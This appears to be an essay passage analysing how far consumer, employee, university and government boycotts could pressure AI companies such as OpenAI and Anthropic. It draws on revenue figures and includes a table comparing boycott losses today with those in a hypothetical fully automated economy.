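Tesla lost many customers during the boycott of its cars, and its share price fell by about half between December 2024 and the following spring. But the price reached a new record before the end of 2025, leaving Musk's shares worth more than before the boycott. Many investors were betting on self-driving taxis and humanoid robots rather than on car sales. If the value of AI companies also depends mainly on what investors expect them to automate later, boycotting their current products may do little to reduce the owners' wealth.

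### When households are no longer the main customers

Under full automation, AI companies might sell mainly to one another, to governments and to the rich. Some of this trade already exists. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue.

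Ordinary households still pay indirectly for much of the AI that companies use, because they buy those companies' products. A manufacturer that uses AI to design washing machines needs people to buy them. Shoppers could boycott the washing machines, but they would struggle to find out which manufacturers used AI, and eventually all of them might. In an automated economy, companies could also sell to buyers other than ordinary households. Governments could buy weapons, billionaires could buy spacecraft, and AI companies could keep building data centres.

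The last row of this table is based on the assumption that ordinary households supply only 3% of an AI company's revenue. In Anthropic's row, "consumers" means all customers except the large ones.

| | Consumers' share of revenue | Loss if 10% of consumer revenue leaves | Loss if all of it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | About 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Roughly 26% | 2.6% | 26% |
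| Hypothetical automated economy | 3% | 0.3% | 3% |

In the automated economy, even a boycott that every household joined would cost the company less than a tenth of what OpenAI would lose if consumers left it today. People might also be unable to take part. They can live without a chatbot, but if automated farms and power stations supplied all their food and electricity, boycotters would soon be hungry and in the dark, like households in South Africa whose prepaid credit has run out.

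### Pressure through employers, universities and governments

Boycotters might get further by persuading a few large customers to leave. Five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). That averages 5% each, so losing one would cost Anthropic the same share of revenue as the boycott in the worked example. Many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026). Some companies were already worried about the cost of AI (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026), so managers might welcome a reason to spend less.

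Workers have some influence over which software their companies buy. Hoffman (2026) describes in *AI is testing the oldest debate in business* how companies can end up buying software because their employees already use it. Employees who refused to use a product might discourage their company from buying it, though they would risk more than a consumer who cancels a subscription. Anthropic has not named its five largest customers, which makes them hard to target, and some may be technology companies with their own stake in AI.

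Universities also buy AI products for large groups. In 2025, California State University arranged ChatGPT access for more than 460,000 students, so a campaign there could affect all of them by persuading one administration to cancel. OpenAI would lose little revenue, but it would also lose a chance to win over future workers.

Governments could refuse to buy from AI companies that didn't accept certain conditions. American states have limited freedom to do this to influence foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state could probably more easily set rules for how suppliers handle its residents' data. But officials can also use purchasing decisions to oppose limits that many people support, as the Trump administration did when it rejected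 Anthropic's conditions on surveillance and weapons.

Full automation would weaken employees' influence because employers would no longer need them. Public purchasing could still work as long as voters controlled the government, even if they had no wages. But voters with that much control could also limit rents or tax AI profits directly, so they would need a boycott less.
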